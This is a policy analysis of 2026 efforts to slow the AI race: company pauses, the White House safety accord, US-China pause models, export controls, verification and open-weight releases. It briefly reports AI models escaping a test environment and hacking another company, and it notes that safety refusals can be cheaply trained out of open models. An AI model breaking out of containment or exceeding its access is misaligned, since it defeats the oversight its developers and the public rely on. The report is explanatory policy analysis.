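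Liability could act as the fine in the table. If going fast adds a 1 percent chance of harm costing $100 billion, and the company would certainly have to pay, the expected penalty is $1 billion. Courts would apply it to each company separately, so the companies wouldn't need an agreement. However, liability is better suited to ordinary accidents than to the catastrophes in the race models, because a company can't pay more than it owns and nobody may survive to sue after a catastrophe. Proving which AI system caused a harm could also be difficult.

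American companies don't need a licence to train or release a frontier model. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, but not to ask permission. A national AI framework that the White House (2026) proposed had not become law by July. According to Felstead, Anthropic acknowledges that no institution has the authority and technical ability to decide when a model is too dangerous to build or deploy.

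### The attempts of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies then signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, told Fortune (2026) that they wanted the option of slowing down later with a third party's support, not a pause.

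OpenAI also slowed down on its own. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company's largest planned runs of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, were still on hold in mid-August. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September the company paused training and testing of its most capable models, "at a real competitive cost", after another agent escaped.

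How much ground a company loses by pausing depends on how fast its rivals are moving. Felstead cites the evaluation group METR, which found that the length of software tasks AI can complete by itself doubles about every four months. On that trend, a rival that kept working during a six-week pause would have models that could handle tasks about 27 percent longer, or about 67 percent longer after a 90-day pause. A company can probably recover from the shorter pause, but it would lose its lead after a series of them.

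Amodei (2026) proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. Frontier companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would seek agreement with authoritarian countries. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. This fits what the models suggest, because evaluators inside a company can see AI systems before release. Amodei wrote that some kinds of coordination in the second step were legally difficult and would need government support.

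Other companies responded quickly. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Three days later, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body. The Straits Times (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, describes a plan for self-regulation modelled on the regulator that oversees American brokers. The same day, *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (PBS News, 2026) reported that President Trump and Congress were in no hurry to act.

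On 29 September Trump signed a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, and with Brockman for OpenAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of controls: companies are to monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor to check it as well, and have a board committee oversee all of this. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. None of these measures addresses how quickly companies build their models.

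The accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves, although the text leaves open the possibility of turning its measures into law. Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

Two more proposals came on 30 November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined a law based on risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI can be used to improve AI, and pacing. In *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) report that companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and that Amodei suggested letting the government block training or releases. Amodei still considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable. Anthropic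 had recently pushed back its releases and delayed starting to train its next model by six weeks.

Altman and Brockman proposed that companies agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people. Companies would have to show that they had enough safeguards before crossing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents this as a way to keep building smarter AI while people stay in charge. But Constantin notes that the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

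The table shows where these efforts stood at the start of December 2026, with the Sherman Act for comparison.

| | Status | Effect on speed | Cost of breaking it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's delays | Each company's own decision | Slowed one company for some weeks | None |
| White House accord | Signed by six companies | None directly | Bad publicity |
| Amodei's legislation | Proposal | Would slow frontier companies | Government could block training or release |
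| Altman and Brockman's limits | Proposal | Depends on the limits | Not specified |
| Sherman Act | Law | Discourages agreements to slow down | Lawsuits and triple damages |

Only the Sherman Act is legally binding, and it makes it harder for companies to slow down together.

### Are the companies asking for protection from competitors?

Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning an industry shapes rules to suit itself. He argued that large labs can afford the fixed costs of compliance, but the many businesses that build small custom models can't. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* compares this to makers of brand-name drugs designing an approval process that is too expensive for makers of generics.

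In a reply reproduced in The Code, Anthropic's side says the company tries to support rules that slow the leaders and help smaller competitors. SB 53 exempts companies below $500 million, and Anthropic wants stricter tests for frontier models than for others. Its preferred form of pacing would restrain the best models but not companies that are catching up. If legislation followed that description, Sacks's point about fixed costs would lose most of its force, though exemptions can disappear as a bill moves through Congress. VandeHei and Allen also note that safety advocates worry about small models, especially open-weight ones, so exempting them would leave that concern unaddressed.

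The game suggests a different reason for suspicion, which is that slowing down together can be profitable. Each company gets 6 instead of 3 when both are careful. A cartel raises profits by giving customers less, and a pause could do the same by leaving them with older models for longer. The table includes only the companies' scores, so it can't show whether the public gains enough safety to make up for this. Felstead wants a legal route for joint pauses but, for this sort of reason, opposes a general exemption from antitrust law.

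AI companies could profit from rules that hold back challengers, but they also benefit from the idea that racing is unavoidable, since it excuses them from slowing down. Because these interests conflict, it is more informative to look at what a company would give up under its own proposal. Amodei's proposal would let the government block Anthropic's models and delay their use in research, which is a real sacrifice. Altman and Brockman's would require no obvious sacrifice until somebody sets a limit. Neither proposal establishes how large the danger is, which determines whether pacing is worthwhile.

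### Who could end the race?

The case for calling the race inevitable is strong as long as the rules stay the same. In a 2023 open letter, the Future of Life Institute asked all labs to stop training their most powerful systems for six months, and none did. Companies can keep their best models secret, and antitrust law discourages them from agreeing to pause. Investors have put a lot of money into growth. By 2 December, eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, Congress had passed no new laws on pacing, while models kept improving.

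But almost all of these pressures depend on rules that somebody could change. OpenAI and Anthropic each slowed down for a few weeks, and both still compete at the frontier. One company can do that alone, but it can't make the industry slow down for a year. The companies would have to choose lasting restraint together, and they would probably need help from the law to do it.

Restraining the race between American companies is a *single-actor choice* for the US government, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are all under its authority. Congress could set a penalty large enough to outweigh the gain from going fast, and a legal duty to slow down would also remove the antitrust problem. Congress may well not do this, and might be right not to if the danger is small or if companies in China would take the lead.

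## Do the United States and China have to race?

Speaker Johnson objected that slowing American companies would let China take the lead. The strong form of this argument says that the first country to build AI far more capable than people will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a military and economic lead that no rival can reverse. On this view, neither government can slow down, however dangerous it thinks the technology is.

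The argument for racing assumes that the winner would gain an enormous and lasting advantage. It usually also assumes that the rival is trying to win the same race, and that neither country could check whether the other had really stopped. If any of these assumptions is wrong, slowing down becomes easier, though it might still be hard.

### How large would the advantage be?

People who expect a decisive advantage usually reason that AI can help with AI research, so a small lead could grow. Suppose country A is six months ahead of country B, and A's AI then triples the speed of its research for a year while B's speed stays the same. A makes three years' worth of progress and B makes one, so the gap grows from six months' worth of progress to two and a half years' worth. But if B gets the same speed-up six months after A did, B stays six months behind on the calendar. A gets more done in those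 six months because of the speed-up, but it still has only six months to do something that B can't undo.

The United States was the only nuclear-armed country from 1945 until the Soviet test of August 1949, but it still couldn't keep the Soviet Union out of Eastern Europe or stop the Soviet bomb. An advantage in AI might take effect faster, because an AI that was very good at breaking into computers could perhaps disable a rival's laboratories within weeks. It might also disappear faster. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan 2025) points out that rivals can copy, steal or rediscover AI capabilities. *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* (Werner 2024) doubts that private companies could fully protect their model weights from Chinese spies, even with government help.

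Nobody knows how large the advantage would be. The case for racing also depends on how it compares with the danger.

### When does pausing pay?

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) works out when a pause would serve each country's own interest. In its model, two countries each choose whether to race towards superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds people at nearly all economically useful thinking, or to pause and make it safe. Racing improves a country's chance of winning, but a racing country that wins has a 15 percent chance of losing control of its AI, which hurts both countries equally.

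The table gives expected scores for two evenly matched countries when the winner takes everything. A safe win scores 100 and a safe loss scores 0. C is the harm from a catastrophe, as a multiple of the value of a safe win.

| | C = 1 | C = 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both pause | 50 | 50 |
| Race while the rival pauses | 57 | 33 |
| Both race | 28 | −3 |
| Pause while the rival races | 6 | −19 |

A country that races alone raises its chance of winning from 50 to 82 percent. If C is 1, that gain is worth the risk, and racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. If C is 3, each country does better to pause if its rival pauses and to race if its rival races, so the problem is whether each can trust the other to pause.

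The model has a formula for each of the two turning points. Let r be the risk from racing, W the winner's advantage (from 0 to 1), σ the uncertainty about who would win, and q the chance that the rival would win if both made the same choice:

C₁ = (W/r) × (1 − e^(−r/σ)) × q − 1

C₂ = ((1 − r)W/r) × (e^(r/σ) − 1) × q − 1

If its rival pauses, a country does better to pause when C is above C₁. If its rival races, it does better to pause when C is above C₂. For the countries in the table (σ = 0.1), C₁ is about 1.6 and C₂ is about 8.9. If the winner's advantage falls from 1 to 0.7, they drop to about 0.8 and 5.9. At 0.3, C₁ is below zero, so a country never does better by racing against a paused rival. The claim that countries must race therefore depends heavily on the assumption that the winner takes nearly everything.

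Dasdan concludes the opposite. If rivals hold back, a country that accelerates gains a decisive first-mover advantage, and if they accelerate, a country that holds back falls behind for good. Accelerating is therefore plausibly better in both cases, although every country would prefer it if all of them held back. The left-hand column of the table shows this situation.

The two papers differ on how much a country racing alone has to fear from its own AI. Dasdan accepts that a catastrophe would hit the winner too, and so argues that it is worse for everyone to race than for everyone to hold back. But the risk of catastrophe also makes racing alone less attractive, and Dasdan's case for accelerating while others hold back mainly counts the benefits of winning. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, both of Dasdan's claims are true for evenly matched countries only when C is below 1.6. In the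 November 2026 revision, Dasdan largely allows for this, describing the case for racing as plausible but not established and adding that restraint is also stable if no country gains by racing alone.

The model's assumptions favor a pause in some ways. "Pausing" removes all the risk and one of the countries still wins, so pausing here is closer to careful development than to a permanent ban. The 15 percent risk is a rough reading of surveys of AI researchers. With a 5 percent risk, C₁ rises from 1.6 to about 2.9. Governments also act on the danger they perceive, and Roussel and colleagues think the room for a moratorium looks limited at present. They argue that concern is rising, but their evidence is mostly Western opinion polls, open letters and official steps from 2023 and 2024, including President Biden's executive order on AI safety, which Trump revoked on his first day back in office.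 They offer little evidence about how Chinese leaders see the danger.

### What are China's aims?

In 2017 China's State Council set the goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030, and American fears of losing a race date from then. China's later plans focus mostly on putting AI to use. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive AI plan, doesn't mention artificial general intelligence (AGI) or superintelligence. The initiative aims to spread AI through many industries, mainly to help the economy and deal with demographic problems. The five-year plan of March 2026 says China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", which commits it to very little. The government has also made no concerted move to centralise the country's computing power, as a state project to build AGI would require.

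In 2025, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge and the independent researcher Kristy Loke reported in The Wire China that most of Beijing's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was imminent. They found no sign of a major investment resembling the Manhattan Project. They also pointed to steps on safety, including a government-backed association launched that February as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes abroad.

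Chinese companies' ambitions are closer to American ones. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI. Most have much less money than their American rivals. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Alibaba is better funded. In 2025 its chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment.

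This evidence weakens the claim that the United States must race because China already is, but it has limits. Ó hÉigeartaigh also worked on the research behind the Transformer article, so the two accounts aren't independent. Published plans wouldn't reveal a secret programme, and Beijing could change its mind, particularly if an American pause made the lead look easy to take.

### How the race became American policy

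The Transformer article, which draws on a forthcoming paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh and three others, describes how technology companies used the idea of a race. In 2017 Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to keep up. One official later concluded it was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would make American companies fall behind Chinese ones.

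Government officials then took up the argument. In 2021 a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, recommended a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, officials grew more worried about AGI, and the idea of a decisive strategic advantage spread in Washington. In January 2025 Axios reported that Biden's senior officials had made every move on AI to keep China from reaching AGI first.

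Companies also used the race to argue against regulation. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz said that a California bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on Trump's AI Action Plan and tied it to every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data. Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the story of a race to decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction" because it misdescribes China and could become self-fulfilling. Werner argued in 2024 that the more Americans talk of a winner-take-all contest, the more reason Chinese leaders have to speed up, which then seems to confirm the talk.

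Lobbying doesn't make a claim false, and some people who say the two countries must race gain little from saying so. Defenders of the claim answer that the rivalry exists whatever companies say about it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that a technological lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Werner, a critic of the rhetoric, also believes that AI is too powerful to let a rival lead in it. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke themselves call competition between the two countries inevitable for now.

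So the disagreement is about whether the rivalry has an end point. Even people who accept that there is a race support opposite policies. Biden's officials tried to win by denying China advanced chips. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, argued that winning meant having the world run on American technology, and that Chinese AI on American chips was better than Chinese AI on Chinese chips. Accepting the race therefore doesn't make either selling or withholding the chips inevitable.

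### The missile gap

Governments have raced because of a false estimate before. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, American intelligence agencies feared that it would also pull ahead in long-range missiles. In 1958 they judged that it could have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1961 or 1962. Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the fear by boasting that Soviet factories turned out missiles like sausages, and Kennedy campaigned on the "missile gap" in 1960. President Eisenhower doubted that the gap existed, partly because of photographs from U-2 spy planes, but he couldn't say so convincingly without revealing the secret flights.

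American reconnaissance satellites began returning film in August 1960. By September 1961 a National Intelligence Estimate put the Soviet force at only 10 to 25 launchers, and the true number was probably lower still. The United States was ahead, but Kennedy's government still settled on a force of 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The Soviet Union built hundreds of its own, and by about 1970 it had more intercontinental missiles than the United States. Rivalry between the armed services, pressure from Congress and the Cuban missile crisis all contributed to the buildup, but the earlier false estimate of Soviet strength had also created a political demand for missiles that continued after the estimate was corrected.

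The missile gap is an imperfect comparison for AI. The Soviet Union was building missiles, and American analysts were mostly wrong about how many. China's AI capabilities are easier to measure, since anyone can test the models that Chinese companies publish. The comparison fits better for intentions, where Altman's claim of a Chinese Manhattan Project resembles the estimate of 500 Soviet missiles. In both cases, the people making the most alarming claims stood to gain from larger budgets.

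### Export controls

In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them. Later rules widened the restrictions, and Trump's officials loosened some and tightened others. On 15 November 2026 the Commerce Department's export office announced a rule against a common way round the controls, renting American chips in a third country's data centre. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centres now need a licence to use such chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. The rule also requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with exceptions for American companies.

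China responded in part by limiting exports of gallium and germanium, which chipmakers need, and in May 2024 it announced a $47.5 billion fund for its chip industry, according to Werner. Asia Times reported in July 2026 that Chinese commentators broadly agreed that more controls would only push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency. Bessent says Chinese buyers have ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best they can get under licence, while the country tries to build its own. But the 2024 fund was the third in about ten years, so China wanted its own chip industry before the 2022 controls. The controls probably made that effort more urgent, and they also made it harder. Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are many years behind.

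Roussel and colleagues' model suggests how a larger American lead would affect a pause. Suppose the leader would have an 88 percent chance of winning if both countries made the same choice. If C is above about 1.4, the leader does better to pause whatever its rival does. Once the leader has paused, the country behind does better to join it only if C is above about 3.6. Between those values, the leader pauses and the other country races to catch up. Above 3.6, both pause. Controls that widen the lead may therefore make restraint safer for Washington but less attractive to Beijing. Whether this helps depends on how seriously Chinese leaders take the danger.

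### The talks of 2026

Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May to start new talks on AI safety. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials think such talks would give Washington useful insight into China's progress and weaknesses. When Trump and Xi met again in Washington in September, they set up a regular dialogue and a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the American text uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for the technology, and the Chinese text uses "AI".

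The channel was modest, and it wasn't clear which incidents would justify using it (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). By mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff it or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). Bessent expected the dialogue to cover methods for testing models before release. In September, however, Trump had been reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

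The two presidents met for the third time in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He described the agreement once as covering "any military decisions" and once as covering the launch of any "major military operation". The second version would leave many smaller attacks to machines. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side had explained how the agreement would work. The agreement resembles Biden and Xi's statement in November 2024 that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but it covers far more weapons, and soldiers have strong reasons to give some of them autonomy. Dasdan cites one account from the war in Ukraine in which about nine in ten strikes by exploding drones fail because of jamming or distance. A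 drone that can finish its attack without a radio link avoids the jamming.

The talks have produced no limit on training, no inspections and no commitment to slow down. The remote-access rule took effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Bessent's department was therefore tightening the controls while he was preparing the dialogue. The two may be compatible, since rivals can agree on how to handle accidents while competing on everything else, as the Americans and Soviets did with their hotline in 1963. But agreements like that don't end a race, although they help governments survive it.

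### What could inspectors check?

If the two governments wanted to slow down together, each would need to know that the other was complying. Several ways to check this have been proposed.

| Method | What it can reveal | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Satellite images and electricity use | Large data centres and roughly how busy they are | What the chips are computing |
| A register of advanced chips | Where new chips go | Smuggled chips and those sold before the register began |
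| Visits to data centres | Whether equipment matches declarations | Sites nobody has declared |
| Logs kept by the chips | Whether a training run followed the rules | Chips whose owners have tampered with them |
| Informants and intercepted messages | Hidden projects | Anything that nobody leaks |

The logs are the most ambitious idea. In a 2023 proposal by the researcher Yonadav Shavit, chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training. Inspectors would get a record of the run from the developer and redo small parts of the calculation to see whether the snapshots matched it. They wouldn't need to check every chip. If 5 percent of chips were breaking the rules, a random sample of 60 would include at least one of them about 95 percent of the time (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). But inspectors can only sample chips they know about, so the logs would be of little use without a reliable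 register of chips.

A register also depends on chipmaking staying concentrated, which export controls may undermine in the long run if they lead China to build a complete chip industry that outsiders can't see into. Better algorithms are another problem, because they keep reducing the number of chips a given capability requires. None of these methods would reliably catch someone running stolen model weights on ordinary servers.

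Both sides would also have to let the inspectors in. American companies would worry about losing trade secrets, and the Chinese government would worry about spies. China suspended arms-control talks with the United States in July 2024 over weapons sales to Taiwan, so an unrelated dispute could also halt inspections that both sides had agreed to.

Verification can be imperfect as long as it catches cheating before the cheater gains a lead that matters, so the standard depends on the size of the advantage. If a decisive lead took a year of training in a giant data centre, satellites and a chip register would probably give enough warning. If it took a month on a few thousand hidden chips, probably no inspection system would be good enough, and each government would have to rely on its guess about what the other was doing.

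### Who could end this race?

The race between the United States and China is a *joint choice*. Neither government can end it alone, but both would be better off with a pause if they thought a catastrophe was likely and severe enough, and if they could verify each other's compliance. The United States can slow down somewhat on its own, as long as the delay is shorter than its lead, and it can also decide alone whether to tighten or loosen export controls. So far, both governments have chosen to keep competing and to set up a way to warn each other when something goes wrong.

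The case for inevitability would be much stronger with evidence that a small, hidden project could gain a lasting advantage, because then no agreement would be safe to sign. It would also be much stronger with evidence that leaders in either country consider a catastrophe so unlikely that they would race even against a rival who had verifiably stopped. In that case, though, the race would depend on those leaders' beliefs, which new evidence about the danger could still change.

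## Can the release of open models be prevented?

When a company publishes a model's weights, the United States, China and everyone else get the model on the same day, whatever the two governments have agreed about their AI race. Nobody can take back weights that are already public, but whether the next strong model's weights are published depends on perhaps a dozen companies and the governments with authority over them.

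### What it costs to train, copy and change a model

Training is the expensive part of making a model. Sam Altman has said that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train. The Chinese start-up DeepSeek estimated that the final training run of V3, which it published in December 2024, cost $5.6 million. That covers about two months' rental of 2,048 specialised chips, but not salaries or earlier experiments.

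Copying an open model costs almost nothing. Kimi K3, which the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models*. If a compressed version stores each parameter in half a byte, it takes up 1.4 terabytes, which fits on one portable drive and takes about three hours to download at one gigabit per second.

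Changing a model is cheap too. The safeguards in an open-weight model are mostly refusals that its developer trained into it, and a little more training can remove them. In 2023 researchers did this to Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. In November 2026 a joint report by the Republican chairs of two US House committees put the cost for a much stronger Chinese model at a few thousand dollars (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026).

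Running the largest models costs more. A server with eight Nvidia H200 chips has about 1.1 terabytes of chip memory, so the compressed Kimi K3 would need two servers, which cost several hundred thousand dollars each. But renting the 16 chips at about $3 per chip-hour costs about $48 an hour. Smaller open-weight models run on a laptop.

### Weights that are already public

In February 2023 Meta gave its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers. About a week later somebody posted the weights on the message board 4chan, and Meta's takedown requests failed to remove the copies. In April 2024 Microsoft researchers published WizardLM-2 and withdrew it almost at once because they had forgotten to test it for toxic output, but users who had already downloaded it put it back online. When Altman postponed an open-weight release by OpenAI in July 2025 to run more safety tests, he said that "once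 weights are out, they can't be pulled back".

Governments can still limit what law-abiding people do with published weights by ordering hosting sites to delete them, forbidding businesses to use them, and making companies that rent out chips check their customers. The House chairs compare Chinese models with network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. American carriers kept buying that equipment after a congressional warning in 2012, and Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairs think models would be harder to remove, because a company can rename one and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from. Replacing a model can take months of work, but a business that has to switch can do it.

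An American ban on using Chinese models at work wouldn't make a criminal who has a copy of one switch to another model. It would have made no difference, for example, to the break-ins the chairs describe at several of South Korea's largest banks in September and October 2026, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

Developers therefore have to take precautions before they release a model. OpenAI trained a version of its open-weight model, gpt-oss, to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking before releasing the model in August 2025, and concluded that even this version stayed below the "high" risk level in its safety policy. The same month, researchers from EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute reported that leaving texts about biological threats out of the training data made it harder to teach a model the subject later.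 The model could still use such information if it was in the prompt.

### Why companies publish, and why some stop

A company that trails the leaders can't charge much for access, since customers who want the best model will go elsewhere. But it can win attention, developers and recruits by publishing its weights, as DeepSeek did with R1 in January 2025. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, argued through much of 2024 that closed models were better, but Baidu published the weights of its Ernie 4.5 models in June 2025. OpenAI hadn't published a language model's weights since GPT-2 in 2019. After R1 appeared, Sam Altman said OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about openness. The company later published the weights of its gpt-oss models but kept its best models closed.

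Other companies make their money selling something customers need alongside a model. Nvidia sells chips and Alibaba sells cloud computing, so a free model that many people run brings them business. Meta sells advertising, and in 2024 Mark Zuckerberg pointed out that selling access to models wasn't its business.

The Chinese state has its own reasons to support open models. The House chairs quote researchers at a state academy who hoped to combine cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding", meaning that foreign users would find it hard to leave. *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, similarly argues that American companies have a narrow lead in capability but could lose the worldwide user base, and with it the power to set technical norms.

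Companies also change their minds about releasing model weights. Zuckerberg wrote in July 2025 that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source", and in April 2026 Meta launched a closed model, Muse Spark. Alibaba publishes many of its Qwen models but kept its largest, Qwen3-Max, closed in September 2025. The French company Mistral went the other way, keeping Mistral Medium 3 closed in May 2025 but publishing the weights of the bigger Mistral Large 3 in December.

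Companies could stop releasing open models even if no law forbids it. The House chairs report that leading Chinese developers are running heavy losses while receiving support from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised compute. New licences also require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. A company whose model is good enough to sell has less reason to give it away. Kimi K3 is partial evidence against this, because Moonshot published it even though Axios' *AI's manifesto war* describes its performance as frontier-level.

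### How far behind are open models?

The AI Security Institute's estimate of four to seven months was for cyber capabilities. In October 2025, the research group Epoch AI had estimated an average gap of about three months in general capability. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* mentions two evaluations from summer 2026 that found that Chinese systems matched the best American ones on cybersecurity.

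The House chairs argue that nobody can still assume a six-month gap in areas such as hacking. Their main example is a September report by an American frontier company on the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, a Chinese developer also known as Z.ai. The model could build complete cyberattack programs about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. That implies a five-month gap, close to the six months the chairs reject.

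The gap between the first closed model with a dangerous capability and a free copy that nobody can monitor gives defenders time to prepare. A five-month gap is long enough to fix a lot of software, but not to develop and distribute a vaccine.

### What the rules encourage

American policy mostly favours open models. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a supportive environment for them, including easier access to compute for start-ups and academics, and described the decision to release as "fundamentally up to the developer". The Biden administration's export rule of January 2025 would have required licences for the weights of the most powerful closed models but exempted published weights. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a bill to promote American open models and publicise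 the risks of Chinese ones.

The government has been much stricter with closed models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that in June 2026 the department applied its rules in a new way by treating access to a model as an export. Around the same time, a government directive forced Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and the White House asked OpenAI to delay the broad release of GPT-5.6. The voluntary review process that followed has an explicit exception for open models and, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), does not restrict them once they are released. Washington can therefore hold back an American company's model at short notice, but it has chosen not to use that power against published weights.

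The European Union's AI Act slightly eases the rules for open models. Developers who release a model's weights, architecture and usage information under a free licence don't have to prepare the technical documentation the Act otherwise requires, although they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data. The exemption doesn't cover models with "systemic risk", whose developers must test for serious dangers and reduce them. The Act presumes such risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations. Training operations are commonly estimated as six times the number of parameters a model uses at once, times the number of tokens (word fragments) in its training text. For DeepSeek-V3 this gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴, a third of the threshold. A developer can therefore publish a strong model without triggering the presumption, although the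 European Commission can still designate models below the threshold as having systemic risk.

China supports open releases but is also building the means to stop them. Its State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". In July 2026 Xi Jinping encouraged open source in one part of a speech and called for security and control in the next. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) concludes that the government had not decided how to balance openness with control. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that officials were also talking to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai that month about limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models.

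On 16 October the Chinese government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the controls would cover running restricted models on servers abroad, but not foreign customers' use of Chinese models through websites and apps. The commerce ministry adds, in 凤凰网's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), that companies couldn't export technology for AI that writes and mutates malicious code by itself. Open-source releases would get automatic licences, more or less on filing, and the controls wouldn't cover technology that is already public.

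Companies had to start registering certain exports immediately. Six days later, an account affiliated with state television announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered for open release and overseas licensing (*China won’t stop its AI from going global*, 2026). Weights for Z.ai's GLM-5.3 were available to download that week (EconoTimes, *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public*, 2026). The proposal doesn't settle how to treat general-purpose models that are good at programming, which may also be good at writing malicious code. In The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), the columnist Catherine Thorbecke argues that Beijing isn't cutting off the flow of models but is making clear that it could.

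Rules on distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, affect how quickly open models catch up with closed ones. American companies' terms of service forbid customers from using distillation to build competing models. In February 2026 Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. A contract is weak protection against a foreign company that signs up under false names. Stricter enforcement would probably leave open models further behind, but it wouldn't stop anyone from publishing the models they could still train.

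### The argument over openness

In July 2026 some American officials were considering a ban on Chinese open-weight models. Greg Brockman of OpenAI told journalists that "having more models is a good thing" (Fortune, *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, 2026). The next day, 24 July, a group of companies published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026). In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) counted 235 signatories by 2 August, with OpenAI among the later ones. Many of the signatories sell chips, cloud services or software that runs on other companies' models. DoorDash, which also signed, was one of three companies whose use of Chinese models House committees were investigating.

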